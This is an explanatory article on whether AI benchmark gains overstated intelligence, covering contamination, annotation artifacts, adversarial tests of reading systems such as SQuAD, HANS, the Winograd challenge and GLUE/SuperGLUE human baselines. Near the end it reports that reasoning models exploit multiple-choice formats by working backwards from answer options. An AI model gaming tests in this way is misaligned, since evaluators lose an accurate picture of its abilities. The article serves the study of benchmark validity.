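# Skeptics' claims that benchmark gains overstated AI intelligence, and how those claims fared

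## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that a research community adopts to compare AI systems. It usually consists of thousands of questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage that a system gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to decide which methods work, and companies quote their scores when they release a product. Regulators have started to rely on benchmarks too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect them to matter a great deal in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

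From about 2018 to 2024, scores on the best-known benchmarks rose quickly, in several cases passing those of people who had taken the same test. Critics replied that the scores meant less than they seemed to. Some had found flaws in the tests that gave answers away, or suspected that systems had memorised the answers. Others accepted the scores but denied that skill at a test amounts to understanding or intelligence. How well their criticisms held up depends a good deal on what each critic claimed.

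### How a benchmark works

A machine-learning system gets its abilities from examples, called training data, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. To find out whether it has learnt anything beyond those examples, researchers hold back others from the same source, called test data, and run the finished system on them. MNIST, a simple benchmark from 1998, uses small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to name each digit, and its score is the share of test images it names correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in nearly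 half, more often in the older ones.

A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their benchmark scores. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made such contests standard in the late 1980s, after decades of AI researchers promising far more than they delivered. Its Common Task Framework gave every team the same narrow problem and the same training data, and a referee scored the entries on data the teams had not seen.

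A benchmark's scoring rule can favour worse answers over better ones. ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as right if any guess matched the official label. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". Guesses of two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earn nothing, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting on a street.

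Claims that a system has overtaken people depend on a human baseline, the score that a specified group of people got on the same benchmark under specified conditions. In December 2023, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. That comparison means little unless readers know who the experts were and how they took the test. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without these a reader can't easily tell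 whether a small lead is due to chance.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. Evaluators then give them many kinds of tests for which nobody trained them specifically. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that evaluators therefore no longer know or control what data a model was trained on. That data may include test questions or answers, a problem called contamination.

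### From a score to a useful system

Nobody wants a machine that answers MMLU questions for its own sake. The score interests people because of what they infer from it, and the inference usually runs through these steps:

1. from the score to skill on this dataset, including fresh questions from the same source;
2. from there to the skill that the test is named after, such as reading comprehension or reasoning;
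3. from the named skill to general ability, or intelligence;
4. from general ability to usefulness, for instance in paid work.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference into slightly different steps. They borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge: if one fails, the conclusion fails, even if the others are sound. In practice, people often skip the steps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) opens with the complaint that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

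**Score to dataset.** A system's score on a test can be used to estimate how it would do on other questions from the same source. This is the only one of these inferences with a firm mathematical basis. If a system would correctly answer a proportion *p* of the questions from an unlimited source, its score on *n* of them estimates *p* with a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 73% and a test of 1,000 questions, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The calculation works if the questions are a random sample from the source, there are enough of them, and the system is independent of them. Critics who suspected that systems had memorised answers were disputing the last condition.

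An older worry was that if hundreds of teams check their methods against the same test set and keep whatever raises the score, those methods may gradually fit that set. The effect turned out to be milder than theory suggested. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where teams could see a public ranking throughout, but a second test set, used once, decided the winner. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but the order of the models stayed the same, and newer models lost less. Recht's team attributed the drop to small differences in how the images had been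 collected, since damage from reuse should not shrink over time. These findings don't rule out inflated scores for models trained on the web, because their training data may include the test answers.

Critics who questioned whether a score on a dataset shows a named skill were disputing construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They looked for artifacts, accidental regularities in a test set that give away answers, and for shortcuts, rules that work on the test data but fail when conditions change because they are not the ability in question. A difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is given later is called a distribution shift. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so success on it would not predict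 success with awkward ones. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

Some skeptics disputed that a high score on a specific skill shows general ability. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a high score on a known task may reveal little about the system's intelligence. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no finite dataset can represent general ability, just as no museum can hold everything in the world.

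**Ability to usefulness.** This inference depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. When OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar questions all day. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues more broadly that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. Much real work depends on other people and has goals that change along the way.

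A benchmark score can mislead as an absolute number and still be a good guide to which of two systems is better. Hardt defends benchmarks on this ground. On image tests, a model that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too, even a messy one that researchers had built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. He is less sure about language models, since a worse model may score higher because it was trained more for the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific material just before testing. A stable ranking doesn't answer most of the critics' arguments, which are about what the score itself means.

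### A score of 73% without understanding

An invented example shows how the step from dataset to named skill can fail while everything before it is in order. A reading test has 1,000 questions, each with three choices. By some accident in the writing, 600 of the questions contain a cue that gives the answer, perhaps a word that the writers tended to put into right answers and not into wrong ones. A system that has picked up the cue and understands nothing gets all 600. It guesses at the other 400 and gets a third of them. Its expected score is

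0.60 + 0.40 × 1/3 ≈ 0.73, or 73%.

A model that answers correctly whenever a question contains a cue, and guesses otherwise, will score *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k* on average, where *c* is the share of questions with a cue and *k* is the number of choices per question. With three choices and cues in 60% of the questions, that is about 73%. Blind guessing would give 33%, so 73% looks like a real if imperfect ability to read.

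Now take a second system, which truly can answer 60% of the questions, cue or no cue, and guesses at the rest. The same sum gives it the same 73%. The two come apart only when somebody splits the test:

| | All 1,000 questions | 600 with the cue | 400 without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that follows the cue | 73% | 100% | 33% |
| System that can answer 60% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

On the 400 questions without the cue, the first system should get about 133 right, give or take 19 by chance, and the second about 293. That gap is too large to be explained by luck. But fresh questions from the same writers would not reveal that the first system relies on the cue, because they would contain it just as often. The system would reproduce its 73% score.

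In practice, a cue usually makes an answer more likely without determining it, and a system may use cues on some questions and a better method on others. Finding a cue therefore shows only that a system could have reached its score by relying on it. To show that it did, someone has to remove the cue and run the system again.

### Three kinds of claim

Critics often made several claims in one sentence. A typical example, invented here, is "The system's 90% is inflated, because it only matches keywords, and no system of this sort will ever learn to read." Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false. The critics did not use the labels that follow.

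A **claim about a score** is that the score overstated what a particular system could do. The way to check such a claim is to give the same system a fair new test of the same skill. The critic was right if the system does much worse on the new test, and wrong if it does about as well. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns about one kind of unfair test, a set that researchers assemble entirely from questions a chosen system gets wrong. That system scores zero on the set however able it is.

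A **claim about the cause** is that the system reached its score through a shortcut, an artifact or memorization. The critic has to show that the system could have used this method and that it did, so that its score drops when the method is no longer available. If the score doesn't drop, the claim fails. The claim about the cause can also be wrong when the claim about the score is right. For example, a critic might blame keywords for a score that was inflated by contamination.

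A later system's success refutes neither of these, and an experiment from 2017 shows why. Jia and Liang used a simple algorithm to add misleading text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, in a way that did not fool people. Bowman sets out what followed, in F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. The best system that Jia and Liang studied, ReasoNet, fell from 81 on the original questions to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 on the original and 69 on the same altered version. Nothing XLNet did in 2019 makes ReasoNet a better reader in 2017, and the 81 still overstated what ReasoNet could do. (XLNet's own score still fell by 20 points, which a critic of XLNet could fairly have brought up.)

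Bowman himself criticized the opposite mistake, in which authors kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. In a random sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained language models, he found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and that the analysis typically came nearly three years after the model's release.

A **claim about the limit** is that systems of this kind would not acquire the ability, or not by this route. A single later system of the kind the critic described is enough to refute the claim if it shows the ability on a test free of artifacts and contamination. The exact wording matters. Suppose a critic said that predicting text would never by itself produce sound arithmetic, and a later model does sound arithmetic after further training on problems with checkable answers. That model refutes the broader claim that machines of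 this general type would never do arithmetic, but the narrower claim about text prediction alone may still stand. The fair test is the one the critic named or would have accepted at the time, not a harder one the critic thinks of afterwards or an easier one a company prefers.

Confirming a claim about the limit is harder. Continued failure supports it a little more each year but never proves it, though if the critic set a date, the claim can be settled then. Some claims of this kind can't be tested by any score, high or low. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, but observes that the argument then gives no basis for predicting how well such a system will do on tasks made entirely of text.

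The main critics here wrote within a few years of each other. After Jia and Liang, Gururangan and colleagues (2018), Niven and Kao (2019), and McCoy and colleagues (2019) also published experiments on language tests. Barbu and colleagues (2019) and Geirhos and colleagues (2020) raised similar doubts about image recognition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a broad critique of deep learning in 2018. Chollet's paper followed in 2019, Bender and Koller's in 2020, and Raji and colleagues' in 2021. By 2024, Narayanan was making the point about real work. Eriksson and colleagues collected roughly 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, and almost 55% of them had appeared in 2023 or later.

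## Language tests that could be answered without reading

Researchers who doubted the scores on language tests checked them in two main ways. Some changed the text so that a system relying on superficial matches would answer incorrectly. Others removed something a reader should need, such as the passage, and tested the system on the rest. Most of this work appeared between 2017 and 2019. Many of the questions had been written by crowd workers, people who do short tasks online for small payments, and their habits strongly affected the results.

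### A misleading sentence in SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of text in the paragraph. By mid-2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, against 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, asked whether such systems could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely has words in common with it. Their algorithm, AddSent, produces a misleading sentence in four steps:

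1. It alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, from a list of 26 types. Here the false answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
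4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that lowers the system's score most. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because they were scored on the worst of up to five attempts, which picks up ordinary slips. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems still averaged about 47. They also tested four of the systems with strings of ten words, chosen by trial and error without regard to grammar, and the average for those four fell to 6.7.

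People did almost as well with the random sentences added as they did on the original paragraphs, so the claim about the score holds. A score of 75 overstated how well these systems read. The claim about the cause is also well supported, because the added sentence had little in its favor except words shared with the question and an answer of the right type. Jia and Liang made no claim about the limit. They released their code to encourage better systems, and XLNet partly met that goal two years later, when it scored 69 on the same kind of altered question.

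### Taking away the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained recent systems on versions of five reading tests from which they had removed information. To remove the question, they paired each passage with a random one. To remove the passage, they replaced it with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. Four of the tests gave these results:

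| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

(Kaushik and Lipton used different systems for different tests, so only comparisons along a row mean much.)

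In the Children's Book Test, a system receives 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next one from ten candidates. When the missing word was a preposition, the system tested did slightly better without the story. A person could often supply the preposition from the sentence alone too, so these items don't test whether a system can follow a story. The fifth test, bAbI, consists of 20 sets of artificial stories. A system that wasn't given the real question scored above 50% on 14 of them.

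SQuAD did very well by this measure, although Jia and Liang had exposed a lot of word-matching on it. Leaving out part of the input catches some shortcuts but can miss word-matching, because a test can require both the question and the passage and still reward a system for finding words they share.

Kaushik and Lipton wanted anyone who publishes a reading test to report such partial scores. They suspected that researchers had an incentive to omit them, since a paper introducing a dataset may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering baselines.

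### How crowd workers gave the answers away

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or is neutral (leaves it open). Some researchers thought that doing this perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. The GLUE benchmark collection included several versions of the task.

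For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, crowd workers received photo captions as premises. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found shortcuts the workers seem to have taken. For true sentences, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. For possible ones, they added a purpose or a reason. For false ones, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. Because many photos showed dogs, "cat" also became a sign of a false sentence. The instructions may have made this worse, since their sample true sentence included "animals" and "outdoors" and their sample possible sentence included a purpose, "to catch a stick", all of which became cues.

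None of these sentences is a wrong answer to the worker's task. The trouble is in how the words are distributed over the labels. For a word *w* and a label *l*, one can compute

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of hypotheses containing *w* that have the label *l*. With three equally common labels, a word that carries no information has a value near 1/3 for each. A word with a value near 1 for one label gives the answer away.

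Gururangan and colleagues then trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and learnt nothing useful on the other four. On one of those six, which other researchers had converted automatically from an existing language dataset, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result (80.6%) for systems that received both sentences. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI,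 the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written from scratch. Crowd writing therefore looks like the worst source of cues in this sample, though other datasets contained them too.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how far the leading systems depended on such cues by splitting the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress.

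Their claim about the score is convincing, but they are only partly right about the cause. The cues that fastText had learnt pointed to a wrong answer on the hard items, yet the system answered 72.7% of them correctly, more than twice what guessing would give, so it must have made some use of the premise. The way the hard items were selected may also explain part of the drop, since ambiguous or badly labelled items were more likely to be included.

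### The word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a cue in the relation between the two sentences. They suspected that systems followed a simple rule: answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Consider this pair from their test set, HANS:

- Premise: The doctors visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctors.

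The rule checks "the", "lawyer", "visited" and "doctors", finds all four in the premise and gives "entailment". That is wrong, because the premise leaves open whether the lawyer visited the doctors. The rule would also give "entailment" for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", and it would be right, even though it doesn't check who advised whom.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

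McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from templates to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The team tested four systems trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text and that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular tasks. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four systems were nearly always correct on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. On the other pairs, most scores were under 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on swapped pairs like the one with the doctors and the lawyer. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but their errors fell about equally on both kinds of pair, so the rule can't explain them.

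Scores that far below chance are better evidence of the cause than an ordinary drop. A system that guessed would get about half the answers right, so one that gets almost all of them wrong must be consistently applying a wrong method.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether BERT and the other systems could do better with additional training data. They added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to the roughly 393,000 in MultiNLI and trained the systems again. The systems then generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). This is evidence against any claim that systems like BERT could not learn to use word order here, and McCoy and colleagues attributed the earlier failures mostly to the training data. When they left some types of pair out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types well but scored 0% on true pairs with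 a passive premise, probably because the added data still contained many false pairs of that kind.

### An argument test where BERT fell to chance

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a system a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions. The system must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The best of BERT's 20 runs scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task, and the median was 71%.

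Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that surprising, since the task seemed to need knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. They looked for words that occur in one assumption and not in the other. The word "not" did so in 64% of all items, and in those items the assumption with "not" was right 61% of the time. A system that followed "not" and otherwise guessed would score

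0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

On the test items alone, "not" was right only 52% of the time, so the same rule would do barely better than a coin toss and cannot by itself explain BERT's 77%. But Niven and Kao found many other weak cues, including "is", "do" and "are". When they gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still got 71%.

They then removed the cues by adding a copy of each test item with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right one. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. With both versions in the test, every word appears equally often in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

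This result is a very clear confirmation of the claims about score and cause, since BERT's whole advantage over guessing disappeared once the cues were gone. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learnt nothing about argument comprehension, which is a fair description of what it learnt from this dataset. But BERT had only 1,210 training examples, so the result doesn't settle whether it could have learnt more from better data.

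### Repairing the tests

Niven and Kao could balance out the cues by adding copies of the examples with the claim negated, because negating the claim happened to reverse the answer. Few datasets allow that. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar's team at Stanford instead added questions with no answer in the passage. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) explains that this version, SQuAD 2.0, was meant to test whether systems can recognise such questions. A system that always returns the phrase with the best word match gets them wrong.

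A more general fix is adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a simple system on the items and discard those it answers easily. Gururangan and colleagues warned early that this can create new cues. If researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral sentences, and a system can learn that pattern instead. Filtering also removes good examples, such as those that teach a system that a dog is an animal.

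Another option is to change the training rather than the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts with a model that receives only the hypothesis. Product-of-experts training trains a second model alongside one like this and multiplies their predictions, so the second model gains little from cues that the first already uses.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

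In 2011, the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by a word or phrase and have opposite answers. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. With "small" in place of "large", "it" means the suitcase. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to. Any cue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it will be right only half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve. He and his colleagues thought that a system would need common-sense knowledge to do well.

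*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how systems' scores rose. At the only official competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions, where guessing would give a little under half. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. People get about 95%. The successful systems were language models that researchers had trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on similar pronoun problems.

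Trichelair and colleagues found that simple association could still solve 37 of the 273 sentences (for example, people repair roofs more often than trees). But these are too few to explain the result. Even if a system got all 37 right by association, it would need about 89% on the rest to score 90.1% overall. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues objected more broadly, attributing strong results to lenient scoring, remaining artifacts and knowledge leaking in from the training data. Performance dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Their experiments covered models fine-tuned on labelled examples, not the later models that succeeded without such training.

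Kocijan and colleagues include Davis, who wrote most of the test sentences, and the critic Gary Marcus. They accept that machines have beaten the challenge, and say their own side was wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense for this task because people do. They also regret that the sentences covered so little everyday knowledge, and think that tests that are easy to mark tend to be less conclusive.

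The designers had said what a high score would show, but when a system achieved one, they changed their minds about the test rather than the machines. This could be called moving the goalposts. In their defence, others had warned them well before any system succeeded. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques to solve the pronoun problem without making any progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right.

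He was right that systems would beat the test, but he seems to have expected them to use special tricks for a narrow problem. They succeeded mainly through general training on text, with some fine-tuning. The test's designers had implied that no system without common-sense reasoning would pass. Kocijan and colleagues deny that the winning systems had such reasoning consistently, so by their account the designers' claim was false. Their evidence consists of errors that language models and other AI systems made outside the test, and it covers only systems from 2022 and earlier.

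WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 Winograd-style problems, was an attempt to save the idea through crowdsourced writing and adversarial filtering. Kocijan and colleagues found that its items were often flawed and fell far short of Levesque's guidelines. They also reported that systems eventually came close to human performance on all the Winograd-style benchmarks.

### Multiple choice without the question

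Since 2023, researchers have often ranked language models by multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. The hypothesis-only experiment can be adapted to these tests by showing a model the answer options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four openly available models on MMLU, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, with a largest gain of 33 percentage points. Meta's LLaMA-2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%.

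HellaSwag combines right endings written by people with wrong endings written by a machine and selected by adversarial filtering. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models could still tell the two styles apart.

They then tested several explanations. To check for memorised answers, they gave the question with four copies of the right answer, or with blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Hardly any models beat the baseline. Next they showed each option on its own and asked whether it was correct. On MMLU and the science questions, the models did worse this way than with all four options together, so they were also comparing the options with one another, not just picking up suspicious words in single options.

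Comparing the options can take real inference. Suppose they are a rusty nail, a melted ice cube, a torn sheet of paper and a bent spoon. Anyone who knows some chemistry will guess that the question asked for a chemical change and will choose the nail. Balepur and colleagues had the models do this explicitly by writing a question to fit the options and then answering it. The models scored about as well as they did with the options alone, and in 11 of 12 cases better than with an unrelated question. For LLaMA-2 on the science test, the researchers examined 43 cases in which the invented question was answerable and the model had picked the right option. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

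The reply weakens the skeptics' explanation of the scores, since a model that works out the missing question is not using a superficial trick. It does less to defend the test, because a score that a model can partly earn without the question is not a clean measure of how well it answers questions, whatever else it may show about the model's knowledge. Balepur and colleagues also think that inferring the question explains only some of the success, so ordinary artifacts may explain some of the rest.

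Newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more to examine. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), researchers tested models with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning, telling them to use "any strategy necessary" to pick an answer. They concluded that reasoning models approach such tests strategically. In *BenchMarker* (2026), three strong models answer without the question, and a majority vote among them flags items that have a shortcut. Models did much better on the broader group of items they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on flagged items than on others. The result for flagged items suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for high scores.

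The format of a test still affects the score. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models, up to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options only when the models reasoned before seeing the options. A model that sees the options while reasoning can work backwards from them.

Removing the answer options can even change how models rank. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that a small model trained on the options alone scores well on unseen items from popular tests. It also compares multiple choice with free answers, checked against a reference answer, on two hard question sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. When models had to write their own answers, some proprietary chat models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose in the ranking, and some openly available models,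 such as Llama 4 Maverick, fell markedly. This counts against the defence that benchmarks at least rank systems correctly.

Free-form answers need a judge to mark them, usually another language model. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes keeping multiple choice, which can be marked exactly, but mixing each question's options with plausible answers to neighbouring questions, so that the options point less clearly to one question. Removing the right answer from the mixture also makes the question unanswerable, much as in SQuAD 2.0, and tests whether a model will decline to choose.

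## Above-human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 researchers combined nine language tasks, including MultiNLI and tasks made from SQuAD and Winograd sentences, into GLUE, which gives each system one overall score. Systems passed the human score on GLUE in mid-2019 and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year and a half later. Some people then began to call them superhuman at understanding language. Most of the dispute that followed was about the human scores, since a weak human baseline makes any system look good by comparison.

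### Nine tasks and one average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) argued in *GLUE* that useful language technology must not be tied to a single task, genre or dataset. Four of the benchmark's nine tasks are forms of natural language inference. Three involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, or how similar they are. Of the last two, one involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical and the other whether a text is positive or negative. Teams could train on public examples, but the organisers kept the test answers private and scored submissions on their own server.

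The overall GLUE score is the plain average of the task scores. If a task has two measures, such as accuracy and F1, the organisers average those first. SuperGLUE works the same way, so its Winograd task, with 146 test items, counts as much as a news-reading task with about 10,000.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowd workers to set a human baseline for GLUE. Each worker read short instructions for a task, practised on 20 examples and moved on to the real items after getting at least 65% of the practice answers right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for the small Winograd task), and the majority answer counted as the human one. People averaged 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system in May 2019.

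People were behind on three of the nine tasks. The largest gap was on a set of question pairs from Quora, where BERT beat them by more than 12 F1 points. BERT had trained on 364,000 of these pairs, while the crd workers had seen only 20, along with instructions that Nangia and Bowman admitted they could not get to match the official labels. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it did worse than the workers. They called their human baseline conservative, and scores on the grammar task directly support this. Crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

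Within about six weeks XLNet had reached 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human score. By then the group behind GLUE was preparing a replacement. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to suggest tasks, received about 30 suggestions, and kept eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and BERT could not. People averaged 89.8 on these tasks, and the best version of BERT averaged 71.5. Some of that gap comes from the selection, which excluded tasks BERT already did well on. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close.

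Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE less than two years after its release. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's model of that name scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3 by 6 January 2021. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google system, T5 + Meena, passed the human score at about the same time. Much of DeBERTa's final gain came from making the model larger.

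### Where DeBERTa's lead came from

Microsoft announced that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark", which was literally true of the average. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that this didn't mean systems were ahead on every task. In fact the single DeBERTa model was behind on five of the eight:

| Task | What it asks | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
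| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Does the text imply this statement, deny it or leave it open? | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect? | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers about a paragraph are true? | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Does the text entail this sentence? | 93.6 | 93.2 |
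| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | **89.8** | **89.9** |

DeBERTa's lead over people depended on MultiRC. Without that task, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9, and even the combined DeBERTa models would have been 0.7 points behind people. People scored only 67 on MultiRC, a reading task for ordinary adults, which should have raised questions about the task or how they took it.

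The human scores are also estimates from small samples. The SuperGLUE team tested people on 100 BoolQ items, which gives a typical error of about 3 points. Other researchers used 300 items for WiC, which gives an error of a little over 2 points. These two tasks alone make the human average uncertain by about half a point, five times the single model's lead, so the January 2021 result is fairly read as a tie.

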